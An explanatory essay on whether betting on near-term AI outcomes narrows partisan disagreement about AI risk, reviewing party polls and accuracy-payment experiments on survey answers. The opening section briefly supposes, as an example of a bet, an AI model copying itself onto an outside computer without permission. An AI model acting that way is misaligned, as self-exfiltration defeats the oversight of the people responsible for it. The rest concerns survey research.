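# Whether betting on near-term AI outcomes narrows partisan disagreement about AI risk

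## The disagreement about AI risk and the proposal to bet on it

AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence causes serious harm, ranging from lost jobs and hacked computers to existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a collapse from which humanity does not recover. People disagree widely about how likely the worst harms are. One proposal for narrowing the disagreement is for people on opposing sides to bet money on what AI will do in the next few years. For instance, two people might bet on whether any AI company will report before the end of 2028 that one of its models copied itself onto an outside computer without permission. Supporters expect that having money at stake, and later seeing who won, will bring the two closer to agreement about how likely the worst harms are.

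Betting is appealing because it makes being wrong cost money, whereas someone who tells a pollster that AI is harmless, or that it will kill everyone, loses nothing if the claim is false. The two sides also have to agree in advance on a sentence, a date and a source that will settle the matter (forecasters call the settling "resolution"), so neither can later claim to have meant something else. The odds they accept also indicate how likely they think the event is. For example, a person willing to risk $10 to win $40 is acting as if the event has at least a 20% chance.

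Betting on extinction is pointless because the winner could not collect, and many forecasts of catastrophe reach decades ahead. The proposal is therefore to bet on a near-term question instead. How well this works depends largely on how closely that question bears on the one people disagree about, and on who is disagreeing. Democrats and Republicans give different answers about AI in opinion surveys, but their disagreement has little in common with the one among forecasters who study AI, who give very different probabilities of catastrophe.

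### Democrats and Republicans

The partisan gap is the difference between the average answers of Democrats and Republicans to the same question. On AI, it has changed direction within a few years. Since 2021, the nonpartisan Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both (wording from Pew Research Center, 2026). Republicans were more worried at first. In 2023, about 59% of them chose "more concerned than excited", against 46% of Democrats, a gap of 13 points. Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* puts the Republican lead at about 15 points in both 2021 and 2023. The lead had gone by June 2025, when 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats chose that answer in a survey of 5,023 adults (Anderson and Bishop, 2025, *Republicans,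 Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*).

Between 2023 and 2025 Republicans became less worried about AI and Democrats more worried, but these changes nearly cancelled out in the national average. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) puts the share of all adults who are more concerned than excited at 52% in 2023, 51% in 2024, 50% in 2025 and 52% in June 2026.

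In 2026 polls, Democrats were more worried about AI than Republicans on most questions, by margins that ranged from almost nothing to 30 points. The Economist and the polling company YouGov surveyed Americans on September 18–21, and YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports the results by party. AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research organization at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults on September 24–28, and Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports the findings. The latest poll, by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, asked about a list of particular risks, and ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) appeared on October 21. The earlier polls are a July YouGov poll on the pace of AI, a survey by the University of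 Wisconsin–Madison (2026), and the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which covers two waves of interviews with about 1,300 adults each.

| What respondents said | Poll | Date (2026) | Democrats | Republicans | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk that AI increases economic inequality | ABC News | Published October 21 | 66% | 36% | 30 |
| The risks of AI are very serious | YouGov | September 18–21 | 53% | 29% | 24 |
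| AI technology in the U.S. is developing too quickly | Labow | September 24–28 | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| The government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center | June 16–July 19 | 80% | 58% | 22 |
| High risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | ABC News | Published October 21 | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| AI is advancing too quickly | YouGov | July | 68% | 56% | 12 |
| AI's impact on the U.S. over the next 10 years will be negative | Annenberg Public Policy Center | June 16–July 19 | 41% | 36% | 5 |
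| AI is at least somewhat risky for society | University of Wisconsin–Madison | July | 85% | 84% | 1 |
| AI's impact on medical research will be positive | Annenberg Public Policy Center | February 17–March 20 | 57% | 57% | 0 |

Some of the variation is noise. The 5-point gap on AI's overall impact comes from a sample of 643 Democrats and 515 Republicans. With the design effect of 1.67 that Annenberg reports for its weighting, the sampling error on that gap is about 7 points either way. Two pollsters asked almost identical questions about pace and found a gap of 12 points in July and 22 in September, but the increase may not be real because the pollsters differed.

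Most of the variation seems to come from the questions, though. The gap between the parties tends to be large when it is measured on a strong answer. YouGov's 24-point gap is in the share who answered "very serious", whereas the Wisconsin figure counts everyone who thinks AI is at least somewhat risky, and on that measure the parties are indistinguishable. In AP-NORC's poll, majorities of both parties are worried about AI's speed. Republicans and Democrats mostly agree that AI is dangerous to some degree but differ about how dangerous it is.

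Worry that AI will end humanity has grown mainly among liberals. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 45% of conservatives and 42% of liberals had this worry in 2023. The later figures are 44% for conservatives and 61% for liberals. (Liberals and conservatives overlap heavily with Democrats and Republicans, but the groups are not identical.) The parties have also diverged in their opinion of OpenAI. Axios reported in May 2026 that the company's reputation score was 12 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats, up from 1 point in 2024. Anthropic, a competitor then in a public dispute with the Trump administration, had a gap of 1 point.

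The timing suggests that politics plays a part in this. Donald Trump returned to the White House in January 2025, embraced the AI industry and has called warnings about AI a "hoax". People's trust in government also shifted with the party in power. In March 2025, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, according to Anderson and Bishop, and Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) describes the Democrats' greater doubt as a reversal. If people take their views on AI partly from their party, then rewarding accuracy over loyalty might narrow the disagreement. But Democrats could equally have been reacting to what the companies and the new government did, and polls can't separate the two explanations.

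Most of these poll questions also can't be turned into bets because no event could settle them, such as whether the government has done "too little" about AI. Some of the disagreement is over priorities, which people can differ on even if they agree on every forecast. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarizes a Politico poll in which 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but split over whether to accept falling behind other countries to reduce that risk. Trump's voters were especially keen to keep the lead.

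Even the poll questions that sound like forecasts are imprecise. The 63% in the Politico poll compares with 73% in the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which asked Americans whether they were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival and counted those who were very or somewhat concerned. Only 33% in the ABC News poll saw a "high risk" of extinction, and Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, found that 27% of registered voters thought it likely. These numbers are compatible, since a person can think extinction possible, worry about it and still not think it likely, but none of them is a probability at which that person would bet.

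### Skeptical and concerned forecasters

The other disagreement is between two camps of forecasters and experts. The concerned camp puts the probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at about 20%, while the skeptical camp puts it at about 0.12%.

The forecasters' gap and the partisan gap in polls measure different things. The 16-point partisan gap on extinction compares the shares of Democrats and Republicans who chose the words "high risk". Two groups with nearly the same spread of beliefs could produce it if one used the word "high" a little more freely. The forecasters' gap compares probabilities of a defined event, and loose wording can explain little of a hundredfold difference. Forecasters have usually thought about the question for a long time and can say what would change their minds, while a poll respondent may be thinking about it for the first time. Money may well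 have a large effect on one of these disagreements and almost none on the other, so evidence about Democrats and Republicans shouldn't be treated as evidence about forecasters.

### Bonuses, stakes and markets

An accuracy incentive is a bonus that a researcher pays for a correct answer, so respondents can win money but cannot lose their own. A stake is money that a person loses if their forecast is wrong. Proposals to bet on AI involve stakes, but most of the experiments on partisan answers used bonuses.

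Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a Republican thinks the one that flatters Democrats has a 70% chance of being right. If a correct answer earns $1, giving the Republican answer instead costs 40 cents on average, because it lowers the chance of winning the dollar from 70% to 30%. If a wrong answer also loses $1, the average cost doubles to 80 cents. In expected money, a stake therefore works like a bigger bonus. Most people mind losing a dollar more than they enjoy gaining one, so a stake probably affects answers somewhat more than this calculation suggests.

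The more important difference is that people can refuse a stake. Hardly anyone has a reason to turn down a free bonus, so a researcher who offers one hears from nearly the whole sample, including people whose views are weak or insincere. Only some people will accept a bet. Some of those who refuse may not believe what they have been saying, which would be worth knowing, but others dislike gambling, can't spare the money, or suspect that whoever is offering the bet knows more than they do. A stake plausibly affects each person who accepts it more than a bonus would, but fewer people accept it, so results from bonus experiments apply only roughly to betting.

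A prediction market trades contracts that pay a fixed sum, usually $1, if a stated event happens. A trader who thinks the event has a 45% chance expects to make 15 cents by buying a contract at 30 cents, and purchases like that push the price up until buyers and sellers balance. People therefore read the price as a probability, though only a rough one, because fees, the wait for payment and traders' appetite for risk all shift it. Traders can also sell before the contract resolves, so a person can profit from a rising price without being right about the event.

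A market price doesn't show how much traders agree, and much of the trading happens because they disagree. A market on an AI outcome could hold steady at 30 cents with skeptical traders who put the probability at 5% on one side and concerned traders who put it at 60% on the other. Judging whether betting narrows the disagreement therefore requires knowing what the traders believe, not just the price.

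### The four links

Betting on near-term outcomes can narrow disagreement about the danger of AI only if four things are true: money changes what people report, betting also changes what they believe, the near-term outcome is evidence about the long-run danger, and people revise their view of the danger accordingly when the outcome arrives. The evidence for each comes from a different kind of study.

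There is a fair amount of good evidence on whether paying for accuracy changes the answers people give. Researchers give a survey to two randomly chosen groups, pay one of them for correct answers, and compare the partisan gaps. A smaller gap in the paid group suggests that some unpaid answers are expressive responding, meaning that they are more partisan than what respondents actually believe. People may also answer questions about AI a little loosely. In Jain's poll of 3,008 registered voters, a quarter thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct but did not rank AI among their two most important issues. Perhaps they didn't quite mean the answer, or perhaps they meant it and saw nothing that a politician could do. The effect of payment on answers matters much less for forecasters, who mostly have no party line to repeat and often forecast in tournaments that already reward accuracy.

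It is harder to find out whether betting changes what people believe, because an answer given to win money looks the same on a questionnaire as a sincere one. A researcher has to ask again when no money depends on the answer, or compare people who happened to bet with similar people who didn't. People's views on AI are at least not random. The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed mostly the same people in both of its 2026 survey waves, and their answers about AI's expected impact on the country correlated at 0.64 over about four months. This suggests that many people have real opinions that a bet could influence, and that those opinions aren't fixed.

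Whether a near-term outcome is relevant to the risk of catastrophe is mostly a matter of reasoning, and no payment can make it relevant. The natural evidence is conditional forecasts, in which a person estimates how likely catastrophe would be if a given event happened and if it didn't. If the two estimates are close, winning or losing a bet on that event should hardly change the person's view of the risk. Bets between Democrats and Republicans face another problem, because both parties often already expect the nearer harms. In the ABC News poll, majorities of both parties saw a high risk that AI will hack secure computer systems and that it will eliminate many jobs, so a Democrat and a Republican might well want the same side of a bet on either.

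To study whether people revise their views, researchers have to follow those who made forecasts and ask them again once the questions have resolved. Someone who loses a bet can pay and still keep the larger view, on the grounds that the event was a fluke or never had much to do with the danger. The polls are weak evidence that ordinary respondents may do this. AI systems improved enormously between 2023 and 2026, while the share of Americans more concerned than excited stayed between 50% and 52%. But that question measures a feeling, and the respondents had made no forecast that the improvement could prove wrong. Forecasters who wrote down numbers before the outcomes were known provide a much better test.

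## How payment for accuracy changes a partisan's answer

Surveys often find Democrats and Republicans disagreeing about matters of fact. In a 2010 Harris Interactive poll, 45% of Republicans and 8% of Democrats said that Barack Obama was born outside the United States. Many political scientists took such gaps as differences in belief, because party loyalty affects what people notice and remember. In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2013) considered whether some people instead give the answer that makes their party look good because they enjoy giving it, even if they doubt that it is true. Such people should stop if they are paid enough for correct answers, so the researchers offered payment and measured how the gap changed.

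### What a party-friendly answer costs

In the model behind the experiments, a respondent can get three things from an answer: the satisfaction of being honest, a payment for being correct, and the pleasure of supporting their party. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them friendly to the respondent's party, and the respondent believes that answer is right with probability p. Let c be the pleasure of giving it and I the payment for a correct answer, both in units of the satisfaction of giving an answer the respondent is certain is true. The party-friendly answer is then worth (1 + I)p + c and the other is worth (1 + I)(1 − p), so the respondent gives the party-friendly answer whenever c is at least (1 + I)(1 − 2p).

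The wish to answer honestly has the same effect as a payment for accuracy that every respondent receives, even in an ordinary survey. Leaving it out simplifies the arithmetic and doesn't change how money affects answers. Let b be the pleasure of giving the party-friendly answer and m the payment for a correct answer, both in dollars, and let p be the probability the respondent assigns to the party-friendly answer being correct. The party-friendly answer is worth b + mp and the other is worth m(1 − p), so the respondent gives the party-friendly answer whenever b is at least m(1 − 2p).

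Take a Republican who thinks the party-friendly answer has a 30% chance of being right and who values the pleasure of giving it at 30 cents. If a correct answer pays 50 cents, sticking with the party costs 20 cents on average, which is a good deal for this person. The cost reaches 30 cents when the payment reaches 75 cents, and above that the answer flips. Someone who takes the same pleasure in the answer but is more or less sure of the truth needs a different payment:

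| Chance that the party-friendly answer is right, in the respondent's view | Payment above which the answer flips (b = $0.30) |
|---|---|
| 10% | $0.38 |
| 30% | $0.75 |
| 40% | $1.50 |
| 45% | $3.00 |
| 49% | $15.00 |
| 50% or more | No payment is enough |

A respondent who thinks the party-friendly answer is at least 50% likely to be right has no financial reason to give it up. A stake would double the average cost of giving that answer and so halve the amounts in the table, but it would not change any answers in the last row.

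Payment for correct answers narrows a partisan gap only if members of both parties privately lean the same way. If a Democrat and a Republican both suspect that the answer favoring Republicans is right, a large enough payment gets both of them to give it. Payment changes nothing if each believes their own party's answer, or if neither has any idea, because neither expects to earn more by switching. A gap that survives payment could therefore come from sincere disagreement, from ignorance, or from people who enjoy giving the party answer more than they want the money.

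### Two experiments with small payments

Bullock and colleagues ran their first experiment in October 2008 in a national online survey by YouGov/Polimetrix. Of the 626 participants, 419 called themselves Democrats or Republicans. Ten questions concerned politically charged facts, such as whether unemployment had risen under George W. Bush. Everyone had 20 seconds to answer each question. Half the participants earned an entry in a draw for a $200 gift certificate for each correct answer. The researchers estimated that an entry was worth about 17 cents.

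They put every answer on a scale from 0 (the most Republican answer) to 1 (the most Democratic). Without payment, Democrats and Republicans differed significantly on eight of the ten questions. The largest gap, 0.239, was on whether American deaths in Iraq had fallen between late 2007 and early 2008, and the smallest of the eight, 0.044, was on John McCain's age. Payment cut the average gap across these eight questions by 55%, from 0.118 to 0.053. It reduced the gap on all eight, although most of the individual reductions were too small to distinguish from chance.

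The second experiment ran in spring 2012 on Mechanical Turk, an Amazon marketplace where people do small online tasks for money, and the analysis covers 795 Democrats and Republicans. They answered by dragging a pointer along a line. An answer counted as correct if a bar around the pointer, about a sixth as long as the line, covered the true value. Each participant answered five questions without a bonus, then answered the same five plus two new ones under randomly assigned payment conditions. One group received 50 cents whether or not its answers were right. Another group could earn between 10 cents and $1 for each correct answer.

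The partisan gap was 0.145 in the flat-fee group and 0.058, or 60% smaller, in the group paid for correct answers. On the question about how unemployment had changed under Bush, where the answer line spanned six percentage points, these gaps equal about 0.9 points and a third of a point. Larger payments seemed to shrink the gap somewhat more, by 56% at 10 cents and 80% at $1. The pattern was uneven, though, and 75 cents reduced the gap less than 10 cents did.

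The 60% figure depends on a small comparison group. Only 89 partisans received the flat fee, and given the standard error of 0.028, their true gap could plausibly lie anywhere between 0.09 and 0.20. Participants' first-round answers, given before they heard about any bonus, suggest the low end of that range. The gaps on the same ten questions averaged about 0.087 in that round, and measured from there, payment cut the gap by only about a third. Bullock and colleagues preferred the flat-fee group as a baseline because answering a question twice can itself change the answer. That concern is reasonable, but 60% still looks high, and the average cut across all experiments of this kind, including those that didn't pay for accuracy, is about a quarter.

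### Paying people to say "don't know"

Payment for correct answers cannot change the responses of people who have no idea, so Bullock and colleagues also offered a further 379 partisans money for saying "don't know". These participants could give an answer and be paid if it was correct, or tick "don't know" and receive a guaranteed 20%, 25% or 33% of the payment for a correct answer.

Paying for "don't know" appeals to people who are guessing but not to people who know the answer. Suppose a correct answer earns $1 and "don't know" earns 33 cents. Someone with no idea where on the line the truth lies has about one chance in six of being right, so a guess is worth about 17 cents. This person does better by giving the party-friendly answer only if the pleasure of giving it is worth more than about 16 cents. Someone who is 60% sure of the answer expects to make 60 cents by giving it, so they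 have no reason to choose "don't know". Without this option, the guesser and a sincere partisan look the same in the data, because both keep giving the party's answer no matter how much a correct answer pays.

Participants who were paid a few cents for answering "don't know" chose it for 48% of their answers, compared with 15% in a group that had the same option but earned nothing extra for using it. Most people who will admit ignorance for that payment therefore give an answer without it. Even when "don't know" paid only a fifth as much as a correct answer, participants chose it 46% of the time. Anyone who could rule out just a fifth of the answer line would have expected to earn slightly more by guessing from the rest, so these participants apparently knew almost nothing about where the correct answer was.

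That inference assumes people care only about their average winnings. Someone who prefers a sure 20 cents to a gamble, or who doesn't want to think about the question, would also choose "don't know". The 48% figure therefore probably overstates the share who had no idea, though that share could still be large.

When participants were also paid for answering "don't know", the partisan gap fell to 0.028, about 80% below the flat-fee group. At the highest payments ($1 for a correct answer and 33 cents for "don't know"), the estimated gap disappeared. Much of this drop comes from how the researchers scored the answers. They placed every "don't know" at the same point on the scale for both parties, so these answers, 48% of the total, add nothing to the gap. If the other 52% show the same 0.058 gap as the group paid only for correct answers, the overall gap would be 0.030, close to the observed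 0.028. Paying for "don't know" doesn't seem to have narrowed the gap further among people who still chose an answer.

The "don't know" option removed answers that people were not prepared to stand behind. In the unpaid first round, participants who later chose "don't know" on a question were about as divided by party as those who later answered it, and their answers were about 13% further from the truth. People evidently gave their party's answer even when they didn't know the correct one.

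This matters for betting on AI because many members of the public must be close to guessing about what AI systems will do in the next few years. If the model is right, a bonus for accuracy won't change their answers. But refusing a bet works much like a paid "don't know", since people who refuse keep the money they would have risked.

### Economic facts and an appeal without money

Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot be Serious*, ran similar experiments on two nationally representative samples, asking only about the economy. Their first survey, in the weeks before the 2004 presidential election, had 618 respondents, some of whom earned $1 for each correct answer. The second, in spring 2008, had 1,511. A third of these earned $2 for each correct answer, and another third were offered no money but read an on-screen appeal for accuracy. They were told that the questions had right and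 wrong answers, that accuracy was "really important" (in red type), and that they would get a summary of their score at the end.

Each survey asked five questions, on subjects such as the unemployment rate, the federal debt and the share of Americans without health insurance. Prior and colleagues sorted the answers into correct ones, errors that favored the respondent's party and errors that favored the other party. They defined partisan bias as the share of errors favoring the respondent's party minus the share favoring the other party. For example, a Republican who underestimated unemployment in 2004, when a Republican was president, made an error that favored their party.

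| Survey and group | Errors flattering own party | Correct answers | Errors flattering other party | Partisan bias (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004, no incentive | 40.7% | 31.5% | 27.8% | 12.9 |
| 2004, $1 per correct answer | 35.4% | 37.2% | 27.3% | 8.1 |
| 2008, no incentive | 38.3% | 33.2% | 28.4% | 9.9 |
| 2008, $2 per correct answer | 34.1% | 35.7% | 30.3% | 3.8 |
| 2008, appeal to accuracy | 34.9% | 33.5% | 31.6% | 3.4 |

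Across both surveys, paying for accuracy cut the bias from 11.5 points to 6.1. The estimates are imprecise (the 5.4-point reduction has a standard error of 2.6), but they agree fairly well with those of Bullock and colleagues, who used different questions and samples and a different measure.

Surprisingly, the appeal worked as well as paying $2 a question. But the study had only 200 to 250 respondents in each group, too few to show that the two are equally effective, and other researchers have had less success with appeals. In *Partisan Bias in Surveys*, a review of this research, Bullock and Lenz (2019) report that Bullock's team and the political scientist Adam Berinsky both tried brief requests for accuracy and found no clear effect. The appeal in the 2008 survey was longer, and the typical respondent spent 22 seconds on its screen, compared with 9 seconds on the standard introduction.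 That may be why it worked, though nobody seems to have tested this.

If an appeal can do what money does, the trade-off in the model can't be mainly about money. An appeal pays nothing, so in the model it can only work by making honesty more satisfying. The effect of small payments also suggests that money isn't the main factor. For someone who gives the party's answer a 30% chance of being right, 17 cents should change the answer only if the pleasure of cheering is worth less than 7 cents, yet an offer of that size cut the gap by about half. More likely, both payments and appeals prompt people to treat the question as factual. Prior and colleagues argue that without such a prompt, partisans tend to treat factual questions as opinion questions. This is mildly encouraging for betting, because it suggests that the size of the stake may matter less than having one.

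A question's wording may weaken the effect. In the 2008 survey, a randomly chosen half of the respondents saw questions that mentioned President Bush, for example by asking how the debt had changed since he took office. Among them, money and appeals had about half as much effect, which was not distinguishable from zero. The difference between the two versions could be chance, but it would be wise to leave Donald Trump out of questions about AI written for a partisan audience.

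Money and appeals also worked only on people who knew something about politics. They made no difference among respondents who scored low on Prior and colleagues' 13-point scale of general political knowledge. Without money or an appeal, respondents with more knowledge showed more bias, which is odd if bias comes from not knowing the facts. With an incentive, that relationship disappeared. This fits the model, in which only people who lean clearly toward one answer gain anything by abandoning their party's.

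Prior and colleagues conclude that knowledgeable partisans differ from other partisans in having a stronger urge to give answers that suit their party. Shen, Sood and Weitzel, one of whom also worked on the earlier study, disagree. Like Bullock and colleagues, they attribute the inflated gaps in commercial polls mainly to guesses by people who don't know the answer. Both could be right, because paying for correct answers can only reveal people who have some knowledge to report. Paying for "don't know" answers reveals people who have none, but Prior and colleagues didn't offer that option.

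### Is the gap "more illusory than real"?

Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015) conclude in the journal version of their study that the apparent gulf between the parties' factual beliefs "may be more illusory than real". This can be true only if the narrowing is genuine, and two things could have produced it artificially.

Respondents who stood to earn money might have looked up the answers, but this probably explains very little of the narrowing. In 2008, Bullock and colleagues included two questions that hardly anyone could answer unaided, on the year of Bangladesh's independence and the price of gold on a particular day in 1980. The success rates were 3% and 1%, with and without payment. In 2012, they assured participants that their bonus was safe and then asked whether they had looked anything up. Only 20 of the 795 admitted to it. Prior and colleagues report in an online appendix that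 excluding answers that took longer than 35 seconds made little difference. Respondents with fast internet connections also behaved much like those who had no practical way to search in time.

Payment might also shrink the partisan gap because respondents guess what the researchers want to hear. If Republicans assume that academics favor liberal answers, a bonus could lead them to give liberal answers they don't believe. Payment should then reduce the gap most on questions whose correct answer favors Democrats. Bullock and Lenz found the reverse on the seven questions from the earlier experiments whose correct answers clearly favored one party. Payment cut the gap by 12 points when the correct answer favored Republicans and by 7 points when it favored Democrats. Seven questions are not many, but the results don't support this explanation.

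The narrowing is very probably real, and payment caused it, because the researchers assigned payment at random. Unpaid answers are also more closely tied to party loyalty than paid ones, and neither result depends on the model. In the 2008 experiment, unpaid participants whose answers were one standard deviation more Democratic were 22 percentage points more likely to plan to vote for Obama. Among those who could win the gift certificate, the difference was 13 points.

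The claim that the paid answer is what the person believed all along depends on the model's assumption that p is fixed before payment is offered, so that payment changes only what the respondent reports. But a bonus might also make people think harder and reach a different view. Bullock and Lenz acknowledge that payment experiments can't distinguish people who knowingly misreport from those who engage in congenial inference, sincerely reasoning their way to the answer that suits their party. The gap that remains after payment is just as hard to interpret. Someone who knows nothing about inflation in the 1980s except that Ronald Reagan was a Republican might honestly guess that it went up or down depending on what they think of Republicans. Payment for a correct answer would not change that guess, because the person is already trying to be accurate.

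The effect of payment on accuracy is the best evidence of what partisans believed. If they knew the facts and hid them, payment should have made their answers more accurate as well as more alike. In an appendix to the 2013 version, Bullock and colleagues report that it did not make them more accurate. Answers in the 2012 experiment were on average 0.28 from the truth on the 0-to-1 scale, both with the flat fee and with payment for correct answers. Prior and colleagues found more correct answers among people who could earn money in 2004, but no clear improvement in 2008, and the appeal to accuracy left the share of correct answers almost unchanged. The appeal reduced bias because respondents made fewer errors that flattered their own party and more that flattered the other one.

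Bullock and colleagues are probably right that much of the gap between partisans' answers is illusory, but that doesn't mean the two sides secretly agree on the facts. Many respondents seem to have had no firm belief, and payment made their guesses more similar but no more accurate.

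## How much of the partisan gap is sincere

When researchers pay for correct answers, the partisan gap usually shrinks but rarely disappears. Whether the part that goes away was insincere depends on why people answer differently when paid. Political scientists have two main explanations, misreporting and congenial inference, and they imply different effects of betting.

### Misreporting and congenial inference

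Suppose a pollster asks Ruth, a Democrat, whether AI companies will report more serious accidents this year than last. Ruth would rather say yes, because that answer reflects badly on an industry that a Republican president has embraced.

If Ruth is misreporting, she has seen the figures for most of the year and thinks the chance of a rise is only about 20%. She says yes anyway, knowing she doesn't believe it.

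If Ruth is engaging in congenial inference, she has no answer ready when the pollster calls. She thinks for a few seconds, and because she dislikes the administration, she remembers two alarming news stories but not the article about a company tightening its safeguards. She concludes that the chance of a rise in AI accidents is about 65% and says yes in good faith. Many survey answers probably arise this way, since few people have a settled view on the number of AI accidents.

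Suppose someone offers Ruth an even-odds bet of $10 that the number will rise. If she was misreporting, she already knows she would lose $6 on average, so she will refuse unless supporting her side is worth more than that to her. If she was engaging in congenial inference, she expects to win $3 on average and will accept. In that case, the bet changes her answer only if the thought of losing $10 makes her think harder and she remembers the other article. If her estimate then falls to 45%, she expects to lose $1 on average and turns the bet down. But thinking harder might also remind her of a third alarming story and raise her estimate.

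The explanations also differ in what Ruth learns when the figures come out. Suppose the number of accidents falls. If Ruth was misreporting her beliefs, she learns little, because she already expected the fall. If she sincerely expected a rise, she has a reason to reconsider. Betting is therefore best at stopping people from saying what they don't believe, but only people who meant what they said can learn much from losing.

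### The inauguration photographs

The clearest proof that misreporting occurs comes from January 2017, when the White House press secretary claimed that Donald Trump's inauguration had drawn the largest audience ever. Photographs showed that Barack Obama's crowd in 2009 was far larger. In *This is what Trump voters said when asked to compare his inauguration*, Schaffner and Luks (2017) showed survey respondents photographs of the two crowds and asked which had more people.

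According to Bullock and Lenz, 15% of Trump voters said the photograph with the smaller crowd showed more people, compared with 2% of Clinton voters. Some people in any survey click carelessly, so subtracting the 2% leaves about 13% of Trump voters who seem to have given an answer they could see was wrong. Congenial inference can hardly explain this, because people comparing two photographs have nothing to recall. PsyPost (2024) reports that when other researchers repeated the experiment, Republicans again chose the wrong photograph more often than Democrats.

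People could misreport only if they recognized the photographs and knew about the controversy, so the figure may understate how many were willing to misreport. This may be why the wrong answer was more common among educated Trump voters. Malka and Adelman's *Expressive Survey Responding* reports a gap between Trump and Clinton voters of 9 points among people without a college education and 25 points among those with one.

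Still, about 85% of Trump voters chose the right photograph. Few political questions have an answer that people can see for themselves. Bullock and Lenz suspect that partisans rarely say one thing while confidently believing another, mainly because they are rarely confident of the answer.

### Two decades of experiments

Matthew Graham, a political scientist at Temple University, has made the most complete estimate of how much expressive responding adds to partisan gaps. PoliSciData's *Partisan 'Cheerleading' Accounts For About a Quarter of Survey Bias* summarizes his 2026 article in the *American Political Science Review*. Graham collected the original data from 44 studies, with about 250,000 answers from 71,000 people, and scored all the answers the same way. Each study used a method meant to reduce expressive responding, such as paying for correct answers or asking people to be honest.

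Graham put the answers to 242 questions on a scale from the most Democratic answer to the most Republican one. The average Democrat and the average Republican were about 19% of the scale apart in ordinary survey conditions and about 14% apart in conditions designed to reduce expressive responding, so the gap shrank by about a quarter. On a scale from 0% to 10% unemployment, the gap between the parties' estimates would be 1.9 points in ordinary conditions and 1.4 points in the others.

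The average reduction in the partisan gap is well established, at 4.7% of the scale with a standard error of 0.7, but single experiments are much less reliable. Of 48 estimates, 39 showed a smaller gap, and only 20 were large enough to distinguish from chance.

The gap was modest to begin with, even though researchers had mostly chosen questions on which they suspected partisan bias. Across the questions, the average answers of Democrats and Republicans had a correlation of 0.81, so when one party's average answer was high, the other's usually was too. The correlation rose to 0.86 when researchers tried to reduce expressive responding.

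Paying people for correct answers reduced the partisan gap more than most other methods did. The 23 treatments that did this cut the gap by about 6% of the scale, which is roughly a third of the gap. Asking people to be honest cut it by about 2% of the scale, as did letting them express a related political opinion, which gives them another way to make their point. Graham found no effect in list experiments, in which people say how many statements on a list they believe without saying which ones.

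Larger payments don't seem to work much better than small ones. Graham found two experiments that varied the amount, and neither gave convincing evidence that it mattered. Three experiments compared payment directly with an appeal, and payment was clearly more effective in only one.

Graham also checked whether some people are more prone to expressive responding. Under both explanations, strong partisans should be, because they care more about their side. The gap shrank slightly more among strong partisans (by 4.8% of the scale) than among people who only lean toward a party (3.2%), but the difference could easily be chance. Strong partisans also started further apart, and the gap shrank by about a fifth of its original size in both groups.

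Both explanations also suggest that educated people should answer insincerely more often, because they know which answer favors their party. Graham found no sign of this. If anything, the gap shrank more among people who hadn't gone beyond high school. This is hard to reconcile with the inauguration survey and with Prior and colleagues' finding that money affected only people who knew something about politics. Education is an imperfect measure of political knowledge, but Graham's result rests on far more data, so it would be unwise to assume that well-informed partisans are the insincere ones.

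The evidence for expressive responding is strongest on the economy, guns, immigration and presidents' popularity, and weakest on COVID-19, beliefs about who belongs to each party, and dating preferences. However, 29 of the 44 studies covered a single topic, and studies of different topics often used different methods. Graham therefore can't tell whether people are more sincere about COVID-19 or whether researchers happened to study it with methods that detect less insincerity.

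The best available estimate is that these methods remove a quarter to a third of a partisan gap. But the insincere share could be larger, because a few cents may not stop everyone from misreporting, or smaller, because payment may also have changed some sincere answers.

### Questions the parties are fighting over

Most early payment experiments asked about statistics that were not central to a political dispute, and the gaps between the parties were only 9 to 15 points before anyone was paid. Peterson and Iyengar (2021), in *Partisan Gaps in Political Information and Information-Seeking Behavior*, chose claims the parties were disputing at the time, such as whether millions of people had voted illegally in 2016. According to Malka and Adelman, the gap was 30 to 50 points in seven of ten cases.

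Dolan (2020), in *The partisan divide in factual beliefs is not just insincere political cheerleading*, describes a study in which Peterson and Iyengar asked 2,700 participants to judge whether statements were true or false and say how sure they were. Before each judgment, participants chose one of five news articles on the subject to read. One was from a left-leaning outlet, one from a right-leaning outlet, one from a specialist source and two from mainstream outlets. Peterson and Iyengar paid 50 cents for each correct answer in half the conditions and offered no bonus in the rest.

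Payment reduced the partisan gaps by about a third on average, a proportion similar to Graham's average for payment. These heated questions differ in how much disagreement remains. Cutting a 40-point gap by a third removes about 13 points, as much as the whole gap in many of the earlier experiments, but leaves 27 points.

Participants who could earn money for accuracy were just as likely to choose a partisan source as those who could not. If people privately trusted the specialist source more than their party's favorite outlet, payment should have led them to choose the specialist. Peterson and Iyengar also tracked the web browsing of 855 participants who agreed to it, and the slant of the news these participants read at home was similar to the slant of the articles they chose in the study.

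Peterson and Iyengar conclude that partisans mostly believe what they say, because they trust news that favors their side. Graham thinks misreporting is the likelier explanation for the third of the gap that disappeared, because payment didn't change which articles people chose, as it might have if it had made them reason more even-handedly. Together, these conclusions suggest that the gap is about one-third misreporting and two-thirds sincere. But the choice of article is weak evidence about how people reason. Two people can read the same article and remember different parts of it, and someone who already feels sure of the answer loses nothing by reading whatever they enjoy.

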